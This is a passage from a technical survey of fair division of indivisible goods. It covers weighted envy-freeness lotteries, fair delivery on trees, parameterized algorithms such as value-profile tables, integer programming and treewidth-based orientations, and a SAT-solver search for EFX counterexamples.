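With equal weights and additive goods, there is always a lottery that is EF ex ante and EF1 ex post. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) shows that with unequal weights, a lottery that is WEF ex ante and WEF1 ex post may not exist. For example, consider two identical goods and two agents with weights 3 and 1. WEF1 requires giving each agent one good, because an agent with nothing would still envy the other after one good was removed. Every lottery over WEF1 allocations therefore gives both agents the same expected value, but WEF ex ante requires the agent with weight 3 to expect three times as much as the other.

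If one transfer is allowed, agent 1 may also get both goods, since moving one to agent 2 would end her envy. A coin flip between this allocation and an equal split gives the agents 1½ and ½ goods on average, in proportion to their weights. *Best of Both Worlds* proves that a lottery that is WEF ex ante and WEF(1, 1) ex post always exists for goods with additive valuations, and Lin and colleagues extended this to mixtures of goods and chores. No stronger criterion in the WEF(x, y) family can always be satisfied ex post.

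Payments offer another way to find such lotteries. An allocation is weighted envy-freeable if some payments to the agents would remove all weighted envy. In the example, giving agent 1 both goods is weighted envy-freeable if she values them at least as much as agent 2 does, and the equal split is weighted envy-freeable if agent 2 values them at least as much as she does. One of the two allocations therefore works however we rescale the agents' values. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair Division via Subsidies* (2026) proves in general that if every rescaling has a weighted envy-freeable allocation with a certain property, some lottery over allocations with that property is WEF ex ante.

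With equal entitlements, a lottery can be proportional ex ante and still give each agent, in every outcome, at least half of any share that can always be guaranteed to everyone. *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024) shows that no comparable combination is possible for arbitrary entitlements.

### Weights on edges

The reasoning for entitlements also applies to graphs with edge weights, such as road lengths in the delivery model, where agents serve orders on a tree from a central hub. A tree with equal road lengths is a special case of a tree with arbitrary lengths, so hardness carries over from unweighted trees to weighted ones. Algorithms carry over in the other direction, because one that handles arbitrary lengths also handles equal lengths.

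Hosseini and Schierreich, in *Delivering Fairly in the Gig Economy*, study trees in which every order has its own road to the hub. If the roads are equally long, dividing the orders as evenly as possible gives an MMS allocation in linear time, but if the lengths can differ, finding one is NP-hard even for two agents. Each agent's cost is the total length of the roads she uses, so minimizing the higher of the two costs solves PARTITION.

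The table compares how hard it is to find an MMS allocation on different trees. Hosseini and Schierreich also require non-wastefulness, which does not make the problem harder.

| Tree | Equal road lengths | Arbitrary road lengths |
|---|---|---|
| A single path | Linear time | Linear time |
| Every order has its own road to the hub | Linear time | NP-hard, even for two agents |
| Every place is at most one road away from a central path | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
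| Any tree, fixed number of agents | Polynomial time | NP-hard for two agents |
| Any tree, fixed number of dead ends | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Every order is at most two roads from the hub | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Hosseini and Schierreich also found a sharp boundary between easy and hard trees, based on how many places one must remove so that no path of k places remains. For k = 4, the problem is NP-hard even if removing one place is enough and all roads are equally long. For k = 3, they found an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in the input size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of places to remove and the number of different road lengths.

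The algorithm for k = 3 requires few different road lengths. If every order has its own road to the hub, removing the hub alone leaves no roads. Even on such trees, the problem is strongly NP-hard with many different road lengths and any number of agents.

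## When can a hard combination still be computed?

A hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm handles every instance, unless P = NP. Fast algorithms may still exist for instances with few agents, small values, few types of items or a simple graph. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a limited quantity k, such as the number of agents, if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the input size, f depends only on k, and c is a constant. Deligkas and colleagues call this the best possible outcome for an NP-hard problem. A weaker result lets the exponent of the input size grow with k. With m = 1,000 items and k = 5, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × m steps needs 32,000 steps, while one that takes mᵏ steps needs 10¹⁵.

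### A table of reachable values

Most fairness criteria depend only on how much each agent values each bundle. With n agents, these n² numbers are the allocation's value profile. Many allocations can have the same profile, so searching profiles is often faster than searching allocations. Bu and Tao use a table with one cell for each possible profile, marked true if some allocation produces it. If valuations are additive and values are whole numbers, an algorithm can fill the table one item at a time.

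1. Before any item has an owner, only the profile with all zeros is reachable.
2. Take the next item. From each reachable profile, make n new ones by giving the item to each agent in turn and adding its value to every agent's number for that agent's bundle.
3. Keep only the new profiles, and repeat until no items remain.

In the four-good instance used to introduce the criteria, agent 1 values the goods at 6, 2, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each agent's values for the two bundles add up to 10, so it is enough to record the pair of values that agents 1 and 2 give to agent 1's bundle. After good a, the possible pairs are (0, 0) and (6, 4). Good b adds (2, 3) and (8, 7). After all four goods, the 16 allocations produce 14 different pairs. For example, agent 1's bundle has the values (2, 3) whether it contains b alone or both c and d.

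We can then test any combination of the following criteria. Here uᵢⱼ is agent i's value for agent j's bundle.

| Criterion | Test for a reachable profile |
|---|---|
| EF | uᵢᵢ ≥ uᵢⱼ for all i and j |
| Weighted EF | uᵢᵢ/wᵢ ≥ uᵢⱼ/wⱼ for all i and j |
| EQ | All the uᵢᵢ are equal |
| PROP | uᵢᵢ ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for all i |
| MMS | uᵢᵢ is at least agent i's share, which is the highest value of minⱼ uᵢⱼ in any reachable profile |
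| PO | No other reachable profile has uᵢᵢ at least as high for everyone and higher for someone |
| fPO | A linear program finds no split allocation that improves on the uᵢᵢ |
| EF1, EFX, EQ1, EQX, PROP1 | Also record each agent's values for the most and least valuable good in each bundle |

In the example, two profiles are envy-free. The first gives a to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2, so each agent has a value of 6. The second gives a and d to agent 1, for values of 7 and 5. Both are Pareto optimal, but only the first, where the values are equal, is equitable.

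If each agent values the full set of items at no more than T, the table has (T + 1) to the power n² cells. For T = 10, this is 14,641 cells for two agents, about 2.4 billion for three and about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ for four. Leaving out one number per agent, as in the example, reduces the exponent to n(n − 1), which gives 121 cells for two agents and about 1.8 million for three. The number of items matters much less. If two agents value each of 100 goods at 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ allocations but at most 101² = 10,201 pairs of values.

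For a fixed number of agents and small values, the table has polynomial size, and testing every profile takes polynomial time. Even deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists, which is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, then takes polynomial time. But the table quickly becomes too large as the number of agents or the values grow. If each agent's total value has ten digits, even the reduced table for two agents may need about 10²⁰ cells.

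The method also needs additive valuations. Without them, the value a new item adds depends on what the bundle already contains, which the profile doesn't record. If each item still adds only a small whole-number value and the number of agents is fixed, the table remains small, but filling a cell may require solving an NP-complete problem. Bu and Tao place these cases in Θ₂ᴾ because one can query a solver for NP problems about all the cells at once.

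### Several measures per agent

Kawase, Roy and Sanpui use a similar table when agents judge bundles in L dimensions. A profile then has n²L numbers, so adding a second dimension squares the size of the table. For two agents with totals of 10, the table grows from 14,641 cells to about 214 million.

To test weak sEFc, where the c removed goods may differ between dimensions, the algorithm also records each agent's c highest values for goods in each bundle in each dimension. It updates these lists whenever a bundle receives a new good. At the end, it subtracts the listed values from the agent's value for the envied bundle and checks whether any envy remains.

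Strong sEFc requires removing the same goods in every dimension. The lists aren't enough to test this, because the highest values in different dimensions may belong to different goods. The algorithm instead tries every way to choose a removal set for each pair of agents. For each choice, it puts those goods in the envied agents' bundles and uses the ordinary table to allocate the rest. There are at most (m + 1)^(cn²) choices, where m is the number of goods.

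Both algorithms take polynomial time if n, L and c are fixed and the values are small. If the number of dimensions L is unlimited, deciding whether a weak sEF1 allocation exists is NP-complete even for two agents and binary values, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve that case unless P = NP.

### Few agents with large values

If each agent uses only a few different values, it doesn't matter how many digits those values have. Suppose there are two agents and each uses only two values. The goods then fall into at most four types, because a good's type is the pair of values the agents give it. With four types of 25 goods each, we only have to choose how many of each type agent 1 gets, which gives 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities.

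Garg and Murhekar used this idea for any fixed number of agents and any fixed number of values per agent. Their polynomial-time method can find an allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' values, or a leximin allocation. Given any fairness criterion that is easy to check, it can also find an fPO allocation that meets the criterion or determine that none exists.

When agents have many different large values, an algorithm can instead list the fPO allocations. Suppose two agents value every good positively, and sort the goods by the ratio of agent 1's value to agent 2's. If no two ratios are equal, an allocation is fPO exactly when agent 1 gets the goods up to some point in the list and agent 2 gets the rest, so there are only m + 1 fPO allocations of m goods. For a fixed number of agents n, Garg and Murhekar use a list of at most (2m + 1)^(n(n − 1)/2 + 1) candidates. With three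 agents and 20 goods, this is about 2.8 million candidates, compared with about 3.5 billion allocations.

To avoid ties, the algorithm multiplies the values by slightly different factors based on prime numbers. The changed instance always has an allocation that is EF1 and fPO, which the algorithm finds by checking a list of candidate allocations. The changes are so small that this allocation is also EF1 and PO for the original values. The same method finds an EQ1 and PO allocation if all values are positive.

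Changing the values and then listing the fPO allocations doesn't work for exact envy-freeness (EF), because an allocation that is EF for the original values may not be EF for the new ones. For example, if two agents have identical valuations, every allocation is fPO, so listing the fPO allocations doesn't narrow the search. Finding an EF allocation then requires solving PARTITION.

### Integer programming for few types of items

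A food bank may have thousands of identical boxes of each of a few kinds. An allocation is then a list of whole numbers, one for each agent and type of item. With three agents and four types, there are 12 numbers, whether the food bank has ten boxes of each type or ten million. Let xᵢₜ be the number of items of type t that agent i gets. Agent i doesn't envy agent j if

Σₜ vᵢ(t)xᵢₜ ≥ Σₜ vᵢ(t)xⱼₜ.

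This is a linear inequality, as are the conditions for EQ and PROP. Integer programming is the problem of deciding whether some whole numbers satisfy a given set of linear inequalities. It is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra found an algorithm that takes polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. For few agents and few types of items, we can therefore decide whether an EF allocation exists even when the values and the numbers of copies are large.

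PO is harder to express as an integer program because it requires that no improvement exists, while an integer program can only test whether a solution exists. If we could always write EF and PO together as one integer program of polynomial size, a solution would be a short proof of a "yes", and deciding whether an EF and PO allocation exists would be in NP. But this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, so NP would equal Σ₂ᴾ, which researchers don't expect.

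Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2020), in *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Using Parametric Integer Linear Programming*, determine whether an undominated envy-free allocation exists by testing the opposite statement, that every envy-free allocation z is dominated by some allocation x. For a given z, x must meet three conditions.

- It uses no more items of each type than there are.
- Each agent values her bundle in x at least as much as her bundle in z.
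- The sum of the agents' values is at least 1 higher in x than in z.

The last condition ensures that someone gains, because all values are whole numbers. All three conditions are linear inequalities in x, and z affects only their right-hand sides. Friedrich Eisenbrand and Gennady Shmonin found an algorithm that decides whether such a system has a solution for every right-hand side of a given kind. It runs in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. If some right-hand side has no solution, the algorithm returns one, which gives an allocation that is both EF and PO.

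For fixed numbers of agents and types, this method takes polynomial time. Bredereck and colleagues also proved that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the values grow more slowly than any fixed power of the input's length, though the number of copies can be much larger. These results are mainly theoretical because, with 12 variables, one exponent in the proven bound on the running time is in the billions.

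Integer programming can also extend an existing allocation. *The Complexity of Extending Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2025) considers cases where some goods have already been allocated without envy and the rest must be allocated without creating any. Nobody will start to envy an agent who receives nothing more, but she may start to envy others, so the program needs inequalities to prevent that.

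Limiting only the number of item types does not always make an allocation problem solvable in polynomial time. *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (Nguyen and Elbassioni, 2026) studies instances with few item types and any number of different agents. Maximizing the lowest value any agent receives takes polynomial time with two types but is NP-hard with three. Maximizing the product of the agents' values is also NP-hard with three types, and its complexity with two is open.

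Limiting only the number of agent types isn't enough either. If all agents have the same valuation, the highest minimum value any allocation can give them is their maximin share, which is strongly NP-hard to compute when there are many types of items. But if the number of item types is fixed, an algorithm by Nguyen and Elbassioni can come within any fraction ε of the best minimum or product of the agents' values, in time polynomial in the input's length and 1/ε.

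### Orientations on graphs that resemble trees

When agents are vertices and each good is an edge that must go to one of its two endpoints, the problem can be easier if the graph is close to a tree, even with many agents. Treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, is 1 for a tree and n − 1 for a complete graph on n vertices. If the treewidth is w, we can cover the graph with overlapping groups of at most w + 1 agents and arrange the groups in a tree. Any two agents who share a good appear together in some group, and the groups containing any given agent are connected in the tree.

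Kanellopoulos and colleagues process these groups from the ends of the tree inward. Once an agent has appeared in her last group, the algorithm has decided the owners of all her goods. For each agent in the current group, it only has to record two numbers:

- the value she has received from goods shared with agents already processed, and
- the value she needs in order not to envy any of those agents.

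Let W be the highest value that any agent places on all the goods she shares with one other agent. Neither number has to exceed W, because an agent whose goods are worth W to her can't envy anyone. If W is 10 and the graph is a tree, each group of two agents has at most 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations of these numbers. The table for two agents with totals of 10 is the same size, but here the graph can have thousands of agents.

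For EFX, the algorithm also records whether each agent has received a good and whether any agent already processed envies her. An envied agent can't take any more goods. In both cases, the running time is W to a power proportional to the treewidth, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the graph. The algorithm also works for multigraphs and can find the smallest number of goods to leave unallocated so that the rest have an EF or EFX orientation.

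If the values are polynomial in the size of the graph, the exponent of the running time grows in proportion to the treewidth, and this is probably unavoidable. Kanellopoulos and colleagues showed that any algorithm's exponent must grow at least in proportion to the vertex cover number, the smallest number of agents such that every good matters to at least one of them. The treewidth is never larger than this number, so an exponent that grew more slowly than the treewidth would contradict their result. The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time and is stronger than P ≠ NP.

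Large values make the problem hard even when the vertex cover number is 2. To see this, take integers s₁, …, sₖ that sum to S. For each sᵢ, agent i shares a good worth sᵢ with agent p and another worth sᵢ with agent q. Agent p also shares a good worth S/2 with p′, and agent q shares one worth S/2 with q′. Each good has the same value for both its agents.

Agents p′ and q′ each value only one good, so an EF orientation must give each of them that good. To avoid envying them, p and q each need goods worth at least S/2. Agent i must keep at least one of her two goods, so p and q can't both get the goods for the same integer. An EF orientation therefore exists exactly when the integers can be split into two sets with equal sums. For EFX, Kanellopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete on simple graphs with vertex cover number 4.

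Large values are easier to handle if few cycles overlap. Given a tree of goods that connects all the agents, each good outside the tree completes one cycle with goods in the tree. The edge-cut width is one more than the largest number of these cycles through any one agent, for the tree that makes this number smallest. *Slim Tree-Cut Width* (2022) studies a more general measure, which is also small when the treewidth is small and each agent shares goods with few others. Deligkas and colleagues proved that deciding whether an EFX orientation exists is fixed-parameter tractable for this measure on simple graphs, with no limit on the values. In the PARTITION example, many cycles pass through p and q, so the measure is large.

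The problem is also easier when few goods have large values. On a simple graph, suppose only k goods are worth 2 or more to at least one of their two agents and all others are worth 0 or 1. Kanellopoulos and colleagues try all 2ᵏ ways to assign those k goods, about a million when k = 20. Each assignment determines the minimum number of remaining goods each agent needs to avoid envy, and a polynomial-time algorithm checks whether everyone can get enough.

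| Limited quantity | Values | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treewidth | Small whole numbers | EF or EFX | Polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with the treewidth |
| Treewidth | 0 or 1, the same for both agents | EFX | Linear time, by a result of Blažej and colleagues |
| Slim tree-cut width | Any | EFX, simple graphs | Fixed-parameter tractable |
| Number k of goods worth 2 or more | Any | EF, simple graphs | 2ᵏ times a polynomial |
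| Vertex cover number of 2, or two agents on a multigraph | Any | EF | NP-complete |
| Vertex cover number of 4, or four agents on a multigraph | Any | EFX | NP-complete |

### SAT solvers

The methods above handle one instance at a time. A SAT solver can also determine whether every instance with a given number of agents and goods has a suitable allocation. Akrami and colleagues did this for EFX with three agents and monotone valuations. A finite search is enough, even though there are infinitely many possible valuations, because EFX depends only on how each agent ranks the bundles, and there are finitely many rankings.

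For each agent and each pair of bundles, the formula has a variable that is true if the agent prefers the first bundle to the second. Seven goods form 128 bundles and so 8,128 pairs, which makes 24,384 variables for three agents. The formula has three main types of conditions.

- **Monotonicity.** An agent prefers a bundle to any smaller bundle contained in it.
- **Transitivity.** If an agent prefers B to A and C to B, she prefers C to A.
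- **No EFX.** For each allocation, some agent prefers another's bundle with one good removed to her own.

We can ignore ties between bundles, because breaking them with tiny changes to the values never creates an EFX allocation. An assignment that makes the formula true therefore describes a counterexample. If no such assignment exists, every instance of that size has an EFX allocation.

Seven goods have more than 10³⁵ possible rankings but only 2,187 allocations, so the formula can list every allocation. Most of its conditions, about six million, enforce transitivity. Akrami and colleagues reduced the total to about 680,000, partly by numbering the goods in the order in which one agent ranks them. The solver took about 30 hours to show that no counterexample exists for seven goods, compared with half a second for six.

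A mistake in the formula would make the solver's answer meaningless, so Akrami and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify that the formula expresses the question correctly. They also used a separate program to check the solver's 35-gigabyte proof.

The problem with eight goods has 97,920 variables and seemed out of reach. In the proof for seven goods, the solver had settled its first seven comparisons between bundles about half an hour before finishing. The researchers adapted these comparisons to eight goods and fixed their answers in a few of the 128 possible ways. In one of these cases, the solver found the counterexample to EFX after about 20 hours, and three separate programs confirmed it by checking every allocation.

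### Choosing a method

| Instance | Method | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents, small whole values | Table of value profiles | Any combination of the criteria in the first table above |
| Few agents and few measures per agent, small values | Table with a number for each measure | Weak or strong sEFc |
| Few agents, each with few different values | Enumeration of how many goods of each type each agent gets | fPO with any criterion that is easy to check |
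| Few agents, many large values | List of fPO allocations | EF1 and PO, or EQ1 and PO if all values are positive |
| Few agents and few types of items, many copies | Integer programming | EF, EQ or PROP alone, or EF with PO |
| Few agents, connected bundles on a path | List of all connected allocations | Any combination |
| Orientation on a graph with small treewidth, small values | Records for small groups of agents | EF or EFX |
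| Orientation on a simple graph with small slim tree-cut width | Fixed-parameter algorithm | EFX |
| All instances with a few agents and goods | SAT solver | Whether an EFX allocation always exists |
| Many agents, small values, no special structure | Price-based algorithm | EF1 and fPO, or EQ1 and fPO if all values are positive |
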